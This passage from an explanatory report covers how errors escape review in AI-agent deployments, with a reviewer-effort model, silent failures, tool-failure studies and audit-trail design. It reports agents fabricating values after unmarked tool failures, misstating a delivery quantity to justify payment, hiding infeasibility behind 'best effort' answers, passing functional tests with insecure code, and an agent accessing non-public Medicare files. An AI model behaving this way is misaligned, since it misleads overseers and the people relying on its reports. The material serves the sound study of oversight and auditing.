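Huang and colleagues find that a worker's choices can also change abruptly. In their model, a slightly less efficient worker may stop doing the task herself and accept the AI's output unchecked. A small improvement in her ability to verify can move her from doing the task herself to delegating it and checking the result. They illustrate how real data would fit the model using only one clinician's 38 radiology cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 45% of cases. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time and matched them on all 14 findings in 39.5% of cases, which in the model implies catching about 9% of the AI's errors.

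### Why a more accurate model may not reduce escaped errors

Above the threshold, the number of errors that escape does not depend on the error rate q. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its agent with one that gets 2% of invoices wrong instead of 5%, and κ stays at 5 minutes. The reviewer now starts with 200 errors instead of 500, so the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 4.3, and 85 errors still escape. Greater accuracy reduces escapes only once the error rate is below the threshold of 0.85%. At 0.5%, for example, the reviewer stops checking and 50 errors escape.

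Halving κ, by contrast, halves the escapes as long as the error rate stays above the threshold. Raising c, for example by holding reviewers accountable for errors they miss, also reduces escapes. Lijo lists two predictions as untested: that a better model leaves escapes unchanged and that easier verification lowers them.

The exact invariance also depends on the reviewer fixing her checking time in advance. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, Lijo calculates escapes of 0.84%, 0.77% and 0.60% at error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, so slightly more errors escape when the model is better. Huang and colleagues describe a stronger effect with a different cause, in which better AI can lead people who verify poorly to delegate work they used to do themselves, and the quality of that work can fall.

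### What over-trust costs

A reviewer rarely knows the true error rate. Let her believe it is q/m, so that m = 3 means she thinks the agent errs a third as often as it does. As long as she still checks something, her checking time falls by κ × ln(m), escaped errors multiply by m, and the total cost per output rises by

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

With the invoice agent at κ = 5 and m = 3, the reviewer checks for 3.4 minutes instead of 8.9 and misses 254 errors instead of 85. She also makes fewer repairs, so handling an invoice takes 5.7 minutes less in total. The additional wrong payments add 10.2 minutes per invoice later, so the company loses 4.5 minutes on each, or about 750 hours a month. A company that records only review time will see an improvement. If the reviewer believes the agent errs one-tenth as often as it does, her estimate falls below the threshold, she checks nothing, and the company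 loses 15.6 minutes per invoice.

A reviewer who believes the error rate is three times its true value loses the company 2.2 minutes per invoice, about half as much as one who believes it is a third of its true value. In a small experiment by Lijo, AI reviewers behaved much as the model predicts, checking less and missing more errors when told that the drafter was more accurate than it was.

### Other ways of finding errors

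The formula for s(V) assumes that the reviewer finds errors at a steady rate, but real review may work differently. Some errors may be obvious in the first minute and the rest very hard to find. Or the reviewer may have to collect documents before she can find anything, which is probably more typical of a system with poor records. Lijo tested both patterns with the Weibull distribution, a common way to model a rate that falls or rises over time. In these tests, the logarithmic rule for checking time fails, and the escape rate changes with the error rate. But in all 12 comparisons the over-trusting reviewer was no slower and let through at least as many errors, and Lijo proves that this holds for any detection curve.

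With the invoice costs above and the same average time to find an error, the escaped errors per 10,000 are:

| Average time to find an error (minutes) | Steady search | Easy errors first | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 28 |
| 20 | 339 | 244 | 500 |
| 40 | 500 | 314 | 500 |

The first pattern uses the formula above, and the others use Weibull shapes of 0.5 and 2. The numbers differ a lot, but escapes never fall as inspection gets harder. This holds for any detection curve if poor auditability increases the time needed to reach every detection rate by the same proportion. Each level of thoroughness then takes more time for the same benefit, so a reviewer who weighs time against benefit has no reason to be more thorough.

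When a check starts slowly, the best policy changes suddenly as errors get harder to find. If errors take just under 16.7 minutes to find on average, the best policy is a 21-minute check, which lets 142 of 500 errors escape. Just above that point, the best policy is not to check, and all 500 escape. A short check wouldn't help because the reviewer would spend it collecting documents. So a small loss of evidence, such as a receipt that moves to another department's system, could make review no longer worthwhile.

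### Errors that lower the measured error rate

The agent's error rate is a known quantity in the model, but the company's estimate of it also comes from review. If the company counts only the errors its reviewers find, each error they miss makes the agent look more accurate than it is.

At κ = 5, the reviewer finds 415 of the 500 errors in the first month, so the measured error rate is 4.2%. If she adopts that figure, she checks a little less the next month and finds slightly fewer errors. The number of missed errors settles at 108 a month instead of 85.

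When κ is 20 minutes, the reviewer finds 161 errors in the first month, a measured error rate of 1.6%. Checking is worthwhile only at 3.4% or above, so she stops. From the second month, all 500 monthly errors go undetected, and the agent appears error-free in the company's figures. With these costs, she eventually stops checking whenever κ exceeds about 7.4 minutes.

This extreme result assumes that nobody hears about errors in any other way. Suppliers will report some of them, but perhaps not the overpayments. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study of visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people often miss rare items. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error that is present depends only on inspection time and effort. If it also falls as errors become rare, a more accurate agent could let through more errors than the formula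 predicts.

### How late discovery multiplies the harm

So far we have assumed a steady error rate. A fault that starts on a particular day, such as a new template that drops a digit, adds errors until somebody responsible learns of it. The number of errors it adds is the daily volume, times the share the fault spoils, times the number of days until detection.

The manufacturer's 10,000 invoices a month come to about 333 a day. A fault that makes the agent get 2% of them wrong causes about 13 errors if it lasts 2 days and 400 if it lasts 60.

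Inspection time also affects how soon anyone notices the fault, which adds six or seven errors a day. Reviewers who catch 83% of errors will find five or six of these a day, enough to see a pattern within days. Those who catch 32% will find about two, on top of the five or so ordinary errors they already find each day. At κ = 40 nobody is checking, so the company can only learn of the fault from a supplier, a bank or the year-end audit.

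After a company discovers a fault, it also has to recheck the cases the fault may have affected. If version records show that the template changed 60 days ago, those are the 20,000 invoices processed since then. Without those records, nobody can tell when the fault began, so the company has to recheck every past invoice, which means 120,000 for an agent that has run for a year. At two minutes per invoice for a reviewer who knows what to look for, the recheck takes about 670 hours with version records and 4,000 without.

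### When the conclusion fails

The conclusion does not hold when the error rate is already below the threshold. If an agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, 50 errors get through at both κ = 5 and κ = 20, because checking is not worthwhile in either case. Easier inspection would help only if κ fell below about 3 minutes. The conclusion also fails when errors are quick to fix. If a wrong payment took one hour to reverse instead of ten, the threshold at κ = 5 would be 10%, and a reviewer would be right not to check an agent that errs 5% of the time. A company still needs evidence that the error rate is low, which requires carefully checking many outputs.

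It also fails when a reviewer can verify the output without knowing how the system produced it. If an invoice has a fixed-price order and a complete delivery receipt, she can compare the three documents, which takes the same time whether the agent keeps perfect logs or none. Alexiou makes a related point about explanations, noting that people trust aircraft because of their record, without understanding how they fly. But independent verification is limited by the documents it relies on. An invoice for hourly maintenance work may have no agreed total to compare it with, and someone who redoes the match using the same outdated policy as the agent will repeat its error.

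An agent that is harder to inspect can let fewer errors through than one that is easier to inspect if it makes far fewer errors. That is a reason to choose it, but poor inspection is still harmful.

Finally, a company can refuse to count missing evidence in the agent's favour. Under AS 2315, an auditor who cannot examine an item selected to test a control should ordinarily count it as a failure of the control. The manufacturer could adopt the same rule and hold every payment above $10,000 whose record lacks an approval time. Fewer wrong payments would then go out, and poor auditability would cause problems the company would hear about, such as late payments, extra work and complaints from suppliers.

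## How errors stay hidden in deployed systems

In many deployed systems, the monitoring software goes days or weeks without reporting an error, so nobody has a reason to look for it. This differs from insufficient review, where the reviewer at least knows there is something to check.

A silent failure is a fault during which every automatic indicator shows that the system is working. For example, an invoice agent might approve a payment of €14,800 for a €1,480 invoice while every tool call succeeds and the dashboard stays green. A person could find the error by comparing the payment with the invoice PDF, but nothing prompts anyone to do so. Crashes and visibly wrong answers are easier to notice. If the agent loses its connection to the purchase-order database and stops, an alarm or a growing queue will prompt someone to fix it. If it approves a payment to a supplier called "#Zx!!", anyone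 who opens the record can see the mistake.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of blindness to errors. Blindness is incidental when a check on data the company already has would reveal the error, but nobody has installed that check. A simple lookup would catch an invented order number, for example. Blindness is structural when no check on the available data could reveal the error, as when a bill for hourly maintenance is inflated and nobody kept a timesheet. Adding another check can't fix structural blindness, because the company doesn't have the evidence the check would need.

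### Errors that software swallows

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a detailed account of silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that has run on one Mac since March 2026. Its roughly 40 scheduled jobs collect material, pass it to language models and send the owner summaries by chat message. The system has 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks, which compare it with a list of declared rules.

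Programs often catch errors so that one failed step does not stop everything else, but this hides the error if the program then fails to report it. In Wu's system, a summary function counted the governance checks that returned "fail". A check that crashed returned "error" instead, so it was not counted, and the summary reported that every rule held. In a related fault, 67 checks kept their code in a field that the checking program did not read, so the program ran an empty instruction for each one and all 67 passed for months. The operators discovered the fault when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check did not flag it.

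Sometimes an error message reaches a person without an explanation of its cause. The assistant's evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad response from another. The daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but the first program wrapped it in a 502 error, the second did not read the body of that error, and the third reduced the error to a code and a short phrase. Each program behaved reasonably by itself, but together they left the owner with an alert he could not act on.

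### Software built for a different environment

Other failures in Wu's system came from code that would have worked in the environment the programmer assumed, but not in the one where it was installed. One component looked for a configuration file in three places, but the installed system kept it in a fourth, so the component ran without its filter for five days. The tests passed throughout because their folders followed the programmer's mistaken layout. The component logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry.

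A missing action is even harder to see. The operators built, tested and deployed a daily analysis job, but it never ran because nobody had added the line that schedules it. A job that never runs writes no log, so searching the logs for errors doesn't reveal the failure.

In the longest silent failure, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS, by default, denies scheduled programs the disk access they needed. The operators tested and rejected six explanations before they found the denials in the operating system's log. Their diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal without distinguishing denied access from an absence of data.

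### Tools that return plausible but wrong data

An agent gets most of its information about a business through APIs, which let one program request data from another. An API can return a success code with data that does not answer the request. *SilentProbe* (2026) calls one version of this error a "silent drop", in which the service discards a filter and returns a larger set of results that still looks plausible.

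Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs for silent faults, which the API does not report as errors. They sent each API a correct query and then similar queries with plausible mistakes. Ten APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The worst case was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs that could be tested for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault.

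A page limit could easily cause a duplicate payment. Suppose an invoice agent checks for duplicates by requesting a supplier's last 500 invoices, but the service returns only 100. If the original invoice is the 340th, the agent finds no duplicate and pays again. Its log would contain a successful search and a truthful statement that the search found no match.

Backup mechanisms can also hide errors. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision system whose source of customer profiles began to time out intermittently. The software substituted stored or default values, which had the right format but lacked important fields. The system's rules treated these profiles as complete and wrongly approved some requests, while the logs showed no failures. Finding the cause required comparing the delays with later changes in the decisions.

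How the model responds depends heavily on whether the tool admits that it failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made a model call a tool and then gave it a result that could not answer the question. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result did not support, or if it refused and gave a false reason. With a prompt typical of business use, the rates over 688 test items were:

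| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The dishonest rate averaged about 19% across the six unmarked failures. The model did worst when something else appeared where the answer should have been. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine widely available agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added a short instruction that defined failure and told the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, the overall dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

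These figures come mainly from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simulated tools, so the zero for marked errors may not hold elsewhere. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that some agents made up data after an explicit error, for example by assuming what a missing file contained. Models also fill gaps when no tool has failed. When *AlphaEval* (2026) gave agents a procurement problem with contradictory constraints, most responses presented a "best effort" solution without mentioning that no valid solution existed.

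### Error messages that become reports

In the failures so far, the error disappears or the data is wrong from the start. A language model can also turn an error message into a false report, which Wu calls failing "plausibly". The clearest example started with a single malformed character in text that the assistant had collected from the web:

1. The character interrupted a program as it was writing a request to a language model, so the request was incomplete.
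2. The receiving server rejected the request with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this error to the same channel that carried the program's results.
4. The next program treated everything on that channel as results and stored the error messages as findings.
5. A second language model, asked to look for themes in the findings, wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
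6. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

The reported crisis did not exist. The operators added several safeguards, and Wu considers the most important to be a change of a few characters that sent log messages to a separate channel. A record of the digest would have exposed the error only if it linked the analysis to the stored findings, where a reader would have seen a list of error messages.

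Wu documents three similar incidents. In one, the monitoring software saved an alert in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told him to change a security setting on his computer. In another, the assistant read a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project and announced a software release that had not happened. The third error came from a backup script, not from a model inventing something. After a model call failed, the script sent leftover headings as the weekly review and recorded the call as successful.

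### Warnings that do not change the answer

Dip and colleagues tested whether agents handle a suspicious number sensibly once something warns them. They ran the test on their own simulated services, separately from the 15 public APIs. Agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, while the researchers introduced faults that returned a wrong count with a success code.

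The harness can detect many of these faults with arithmetic. Suppose a company received 900 invoices in March and 40 came from one supplier. The count for that supplier (40) plus the count for all other suppliers (860) must equal 900. If the API ignores the supplier filter, both queries return 900, and the sum of 1,800 exposes the fault. The researchers compared what happened when the harness did nothing with this check, warned the agent, or withheld the number. The table gives the share of wrong answers when a fault was present, for seven models that anyone can download and three OpenAI models:

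| What the harness did | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld numbers that failed the check | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning alone barely helped the open models, and many of their wrong answers mentioned it. Explicitly allowing the models to answer that the count "cannot be determined" cut their wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, but the results ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The same permission had almost no effect when the models had no failed check to point to.

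Withholding the number reduced wrong answers for every model, but mostly by replacing them with no answer. The open models gave a correct count in only 2.4% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.4% when the harness did nothing. For payments, no answer is often better than a wrong one, because people notice held invoices. The check also misses faults that keep the arithmetic consistent. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

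### Checks that measure something else

A faulty system can also pass every check if the checks don't measure the property that matters. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write and repair security-sensitive code. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 tasks and obtained usable records of 1,030 runs. In 170 of these runs, the code passed the available functional tests but was insecure.

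In one task, the agent had to repair code that let an outsider run commands on a computer. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code still passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. In 48% of the 170 cases, the agent failed to add or replace a necessary protection. In another 31% it introduced a new weakness, and in 21% it added a protection that an attacker could get around.

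Several frameworks included a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the weakness in these cases. Often an earlier agent had left security out of the plan, and the reviewer checked only whether the code did what the plan required.

The 170 cases do not give a general failure rate of 16.5%, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks expecting them to reveal particular kinds of failure, and all the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They also reviewed by hand only the 252 results that their security tools had flagged, so the count excludes insecure code that the tools missed.

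Pandey lists seven ways in which business metrics can look healthy while decisions get worse:

- An early mistake spreads through later steps that are consistent with it.
- A tool supplies old or incomplete data in the correct format.
- Outputs become repetitive while average accuracy holds steady.
- The same request gets different answers through different channels.
- A correct decision comes with a wrong explanation.
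- A system under heavy load skips steps to respond on time.
- A system improves on a substitute measure, such as clicks, and gets worse at its real purpose.

An early error is a particular danger for reviewers when later steps are consistent with it. In Pandey's example, a system mistook one client for a similar one, fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it correctly. Every later step passed its own check, and because the steps agreed, the result looked better supported than it was.

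Pandey says these descriptions come from large production systems but provides no data from them, and the paper's experiments use synthetic records. In one experiment, the simulation holds accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs falls by a factor of about 6.5 over five simulated weeks. Bajaj later cites this result as empirical evidence. Bajaj also collected 36 publicly documented incidents and classified 53% of them as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The collection can include only incidents that were discovered and documented, so 53% is not the share of all failures that are silent. Bajaj discloses that Pandey was the independent annotator who checked the classifications.

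### How long the silence lasts and who ends it

Wu's study is the best of these sources on time to detection, because the operators reconstructed each incident from its cause to its discovery. They documented 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote a note in a file whose name had a special meaning to the surrounding software. The software then instructed the model to answer every message with a code word, which another component deleted before sending the reply. The owner got no answers, which is hard to overlook. The 60-day failure involved a backup drive, which nobody reads the way an owner reads replies. Wu concludes that how long a fault stayed hidden depended on how far it was from anything that observed it, not on how complicated the code was.

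A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. Automated tests discovered almost none, partly because the collection excluded faults that a test caught promptly. The 70% figure may be too high for business systems, because a personal assistant sends its output to an owner who wants to read it, while an invoice agent's output goes to a ledger and a bank. A company that relies on someone noticing errors would have to assign someone to read a selection of finished cases.

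The operators also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether their governance checks could have caught them. The checks in place at the time would have fully caught none in advance and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover the relevant kind of problem. The operators judged that the checks they added afterwards would block a repeat, at least in part, in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). This is their own estimate in hindsight, but when they reproduced ten known incidents, the improved checks detected all ten. Fixing a fault without adding a general check was less reliable. They corrected a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool created the same fault in eight others.

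These numbers come from one personal assistant. Its human operator and the AI system that helped him run it classified the incidents, without independent reviewers. The study also leaves out any failure that was still undetected when it ended, so some failures could have stayed hidden for much more than 60 days.

### Deleted evidence and late notice

Some errors stay hidden because the evidence needed to detect them has been deleted. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes inserted sentences that nobody had spoken. Nabla, a company that sold a Whisper-based tool for transcribing medical consultations, estimated that clinicians had used the tool for seven million visits. The tool erased the audio, which Nabla said was for data safety. Clinicians had to edit and approve the notes, but they could check them only against memory.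 Anyone reviewing a note later had no recording to establish whether a sentence came from the patient or the software.

Privacy is a serious reason to delete the recording of a medical visit, but without the recording, no later check can settle whether the note contains errors that a simple comparison would have revealed. A provider could keep the audio until a clinician has approved the note or, with patients' consent, keep a small sample for testing. The reporting covers software from 2024 and does not show how often current transcription tools invent text.

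In other cases, the responsible organisation finds out late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, between one and three months later. Evidence can be deleted during such a delay. Microsoft, for example, keeps prompts for 20 days. The dates alone do not show whether better records would have led to earlier discovery.

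### Whether better evidence would have caught the errors

The same uncertainty applies to most of the studies above. They trace how particular errors stayed hidden, and in several cases a missing or unread record was clearly part of the reason. None of them measures how many fewer errors would have escaped detection in a more auditable system. Measuring that would require comparing similar systems, or the same system, with better and worse evidence. Wu reports fewer incidents after the operators simplified the system and improved its checks, but warns that other changes could explain the decline.

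Dip and colleagues come closest with an experiment in which a language model judged whether each count was trustworthy. They varied whether the judge saw the results of the arithmetic check, and whether its verdict was only advice to the agent or could block the answer. The seven open models gave these shares of wrong answers:

| | Verdict was advice | Verdict could block the answer |
|---|---|---|
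| Judge did not see the check | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge saw the check | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Giving the judge only evidence, or only the power to block an agent that could otherwise ignore its verdict, made almost no difference. Giving it both removed most of the wrong answers, although the agents then gave no count in about 90% of the faulty runs. The experiment measured how evidence affected the number of escaped errors, but the evidence was a purpose-built test and the reviewer was software. An equivalent experiment on auditability would give human reviewers the same outputs with and without the audit record and count the errors they let through.

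## Recording and reconstructing what a system did

A usable audit record lets someone who was not present reconstruct a decision. In the short delivery described earlier, a supplier billed $12,000 for 500 units but delivered 460. If the company pays the full amount, an investigator who has only the payment and the agent's explanation cannot tell where the error occurred.

### What the record of one invoice holds

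The record needs to include the email and PDF as they arrived, the values the text-recognition program extracted, and every document the agent retrieved, in the version it retrieved. It also needs to include the versions of the model, the harness and the prompt template, with settings such as temperature, to identify what processed those documents.

For each tool call, the record should include the arguments and the result, such as which receipt the agent requested and what quantity came back. It should also include failed attempts, since a repeated request can cause a repeated payment. Finally, it should include the outcome and the approval, including who gave the approval, when, for what amount, and what was on the screen at the time. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* gives security managers a similar list, which covers errors and human intervention but not what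 the person saw before intervening.

Developers usually store this information as a trace, a tree of timed steps called spans. Each span has its own identifier and that of its parent, the step that started it. A shortened trace of the overpayment might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Time | Step | Details in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 09:12:00 | Handle invoice 2291 | Email, PDF, harness version; outcome: paid |
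| B | A | 09:12:01 | Read the PDF | 500 units, $12,000, order 7731 |
| C | A | 09:12:03 | Retrieve documents | Payment policy version 7, supplier contract version 2 |
| D | A | 09:12:04 | Call the model | Model version, prompt template 14, temperature 0; output: requests for the order and receipt |
| E | A | 09:12:07 | Fetch order 7731 | 500 units at $24 |
| F | A | 09:12:08 | Fetch the delivery receipt | Two attempts |
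| G | F | 09:12:08 | First attempt | Timed out after 5 seconds |
| H | F | 09:12:13 | Second attempt | 460 units received |
| I | A | 09:12:14 | Call the model | "Approve: quantities agree with the delivery receipt" |
| J | A | 09:41:10 | Manager approves | Her name, $12,000; screen showed the amount and justification, receipt unopened |
| K | A | 09:41:35 | Pay the supplier | $12,000, under approval J |

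The manager approved the full amount 25 seconds before the payment, so the agent complied with the rule that payments above $10,000 need prior approval. Span H shows that the agent had the correct quantity, and span I shows that the agent then misstated it. Span J shows why the manager missed the error. If the log had kept only the last two steps, the payment would have looked normal.

Many existing logs record less than this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed the logs of earlier agent runs through a program that checks them against rules about the order of events. The program caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

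### What the logging standards cover

An invoice passes through software from several suppliers, and their logs can be combined only if they use the same names and identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes such names as "semantic conventions". Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers inputs and outputs, numerical measurements, model calls and agent steps. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. These types cover most of the invoice trace, but the company would have to add its own format for the manager's approval.

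The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry lists their status as "Development" and tells suppliers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep that version as the default. The software vendor Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. Two programs that follow different versions of the conventions can therefore record the same fact under different names, and an auditor who searches for only one name will miss some of the records.

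The default settings also leave out much of the evidence. OpenObserve, another vendor, says the conventions don't capture prompts and answers by default because they may contain sensitive data, although anyone diagnosing a bad answer usually has to read them. Without that text, the trace would show that the agent called the model twice, but not the false statement about quantities.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard for connecting AI systems to software and data. Its latest release, on 28 July 2026, standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace's identifiers along with a tool call. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes, a trace can now follow a call from the agent's software to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls. The purchase-order database could then log its part of the work under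 the same trace as the agent.

These identifiers connect existing records, but each supplier still decides what to record and how long to keep it. The same release began to retire MCP's own logging feature, which, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, sends log messages from the server to the client. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, developers should instead use OpenTelemetry or, for some connections, a program's error output, and the old feature may be removed on or after 28 July 2027.

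Another change in the Model Context Protocol changelog requires the client to resend a request under a new identifier if the connection breaks while a tool is responding. If the request is a payment, the first one may already have gone through. An auditor would see two payment requests with different identifiers and could not tell whether the second was a retry or a payment for another invoice, unless the harness had linked them, for example by giving them the same parent span.

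In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits the July release with letting companies centrally control which agents may use which systems, but criticizes MCP for having no built-in standard for tracing and logging. A company could therefore have a clear record that its agent was allowed to use the payment system but no adequate record of what the agent paid.

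### Making changes to the record visible

A record is weak evidence if its owner can edit it without leaving a trace. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed gave any protection against this.

The usual protection is a hash chain. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any text into a 256-bit number, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

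h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

The symbol ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash.

Suppose a manager approved a payment of $1,480 and the agent paid $14,800. Someone later edits the approval to match the payment. An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning and compares it with the stored hashes:

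| Record | Text after the edit | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice received | h₁ | h₁ (match) |
| 2 | Manager approved $14,800 (originally $1,480) | h₂ | h₂′ (no match) |
| 3 | Agent paid $14,800 | h₃ | h₃′ (no match) |

Record 3 fails even though nobody changed its text, because its hash depends on the hash of record 2. If the forger replaces h₂ with h₂′, record 2 passes but record 3 still fails.

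A forger who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash from record 2 onwards and produce a consistent chain. He can also delete the most recent records, leaving a shorter but valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the record, but replaying it detects these two changes only if someone has kept the latest hash where the forger cannot reach it.

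Digital signatures make forgery harder. The harness signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who can edit the database but doesn't have the private key can no longer produce a convincing chain. But the company has the key, so an outside auditor who doubts the company needs further evidence.

Outside anchoring makes later changes to a company's records detectable. The company regularly sends its latest hash to somebody it does not control, such as a timestamping service or its audit firm. If the records covered by that hash are later changed, they will no longer match the outside copy. A company that does this once a day can rewrite without detection only the records it has added since the last anchor.

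A company can also anchor a large batch with one hash. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one hash remains. A company could then prove that one approval belongs to a day's batch of 3,700 records by disclosing that approval and about 12 hashes, while keeping the other records confidential. In tests on synthetic data, the Agent Flight Recorder detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

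These methods protect what is in the record but cannot prove that every event was recorded. If the agent pays a supplier through a connection that bypasses the harness, no entry reaches the chain and every hash still matches. Shah and Kathrotia list such unlogged channels as an unsolved problem. To test for gaps, the company needs to compare the log with a list from another source. If the bank statement has 9,412 payments and the log has 9,410, at least two are missing from the log.

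A chain also does not prove that a recorded claim is true, as the false statement about the delivery receipt showed earlier. Even information about where a text came from can be false. In the replay study, one planted line claiming a false origin caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having the software match each tool result to a call it had made and ignore any claim about origin inside the result.

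### Connecting a run to earlier decisions

A trace can show that the agent used prompt template 14, but someone still has to find out who approved that template and what tests it passed. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 puts such decisions in the same chain as technical events. Small programs attached to a company's existing tools write an entry when a model finishes a test, a deployment completes or a setting changes. People add entries for three kinds of decision:

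- An approval authorises something, such as a new model version.
- A risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control, within limits of time or scope.
- An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete.

Each decision entry includes the person responsible, the reason, what the decision applies to and any supporting documents. Shared identifiers for models, datasets and deployments connect these entries to the technical ones.

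For example, the accounts-payable team might start using template 14 on 3 March under a waiver that lets it postpone a full test until the end of the month. If the overpayment happens on 10 March, an auditor can take the deployment's identifier from the trace, list all of that deployment's events in order, and find the waiver. A company can also set rules for the order of events, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. A vendor that will not share its logs can publish a signed reference with a few fields, such as the model version and a file hash, so the customer can at least check that its own records refer to the same model.

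Ojewale and colleagues caution that such a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If errors began the day after the template changed, the change is a likely cause, but a large supplier may have changed its invoice layout on the same day. The researchers built a small open-source version, which suggests that companies can add the necessary logging with little new code. They leave it to later research to test whether auditors reach better conclusions with it.

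### Putting fixed rules in code

Better records make errors easier to trace, and the design of the harness can also reduce how much tracing is needed. When a rule exists only as an instruction in a prompt, the model may not follow it, and no separate step records whether it did. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) rebuilt an investor-briefing agent so that ordinary code enforces the fixed rules.

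The code determines which company a question is about, which sources are allowed, and which of 113 approved factual statements the model may use. The model only writes the answer. The code checks the answer for problems such as missing source links, internal identifiers and advice to buy or sell. If the answer is invalid, the code can replace it with one built from a template. Every stage writes its result to an internal trace.

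Ahn and Kim ran 30 questions three times on each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 270 runs passed the checks that the code enforces, but only 198 passed every check, because the models sometimes omitted a required reference or part of the required structure. The harness recorded these failures, so the results support the claim that the design enforces and documents rules, but they are weak evidence that the answers were good.

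A second experiment changed only how the rules were enforced. Each version had 120 runs, including 30 that tried to provoke a violation. With the rules only in the prompt, all 30 attempts succeeded. The harness blocked every violation and still produced an acceptable answer in all 120 runs. A filter placed after the model also stopped every violation, but it did so by blocking 28 of the 30 provocations outright, and it refused four ordinary questions.

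The researchers wrote both the rules and the provocations, and did not test whether the approved statements were correct. The design would still suit part of the invoice agent's work, because code could compare 500 units with 460 and hold the invoice, whatever the model wrote about it. It would help less when the agent has to decide whether a maintenance contract covers "site services, March", since nobody can reduce that judgement to a fixed comparison in advance.

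### Recording what changes between steps

A trace of model and tool calls may not show an error that happens between them. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so when a task runs long, the harness often replaces older text with a summary. If the summary drops an instruction to hold invoices with quantity differences, every later tool call can succeed while the agent ignores that instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints.

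Their proposal, published in November 2026, adds a record at each of eight points where the harness moves information from one place to another. The examples here apply it to invoices:

| Transfer | Possible fault | What the record includes |
|---|---|---|
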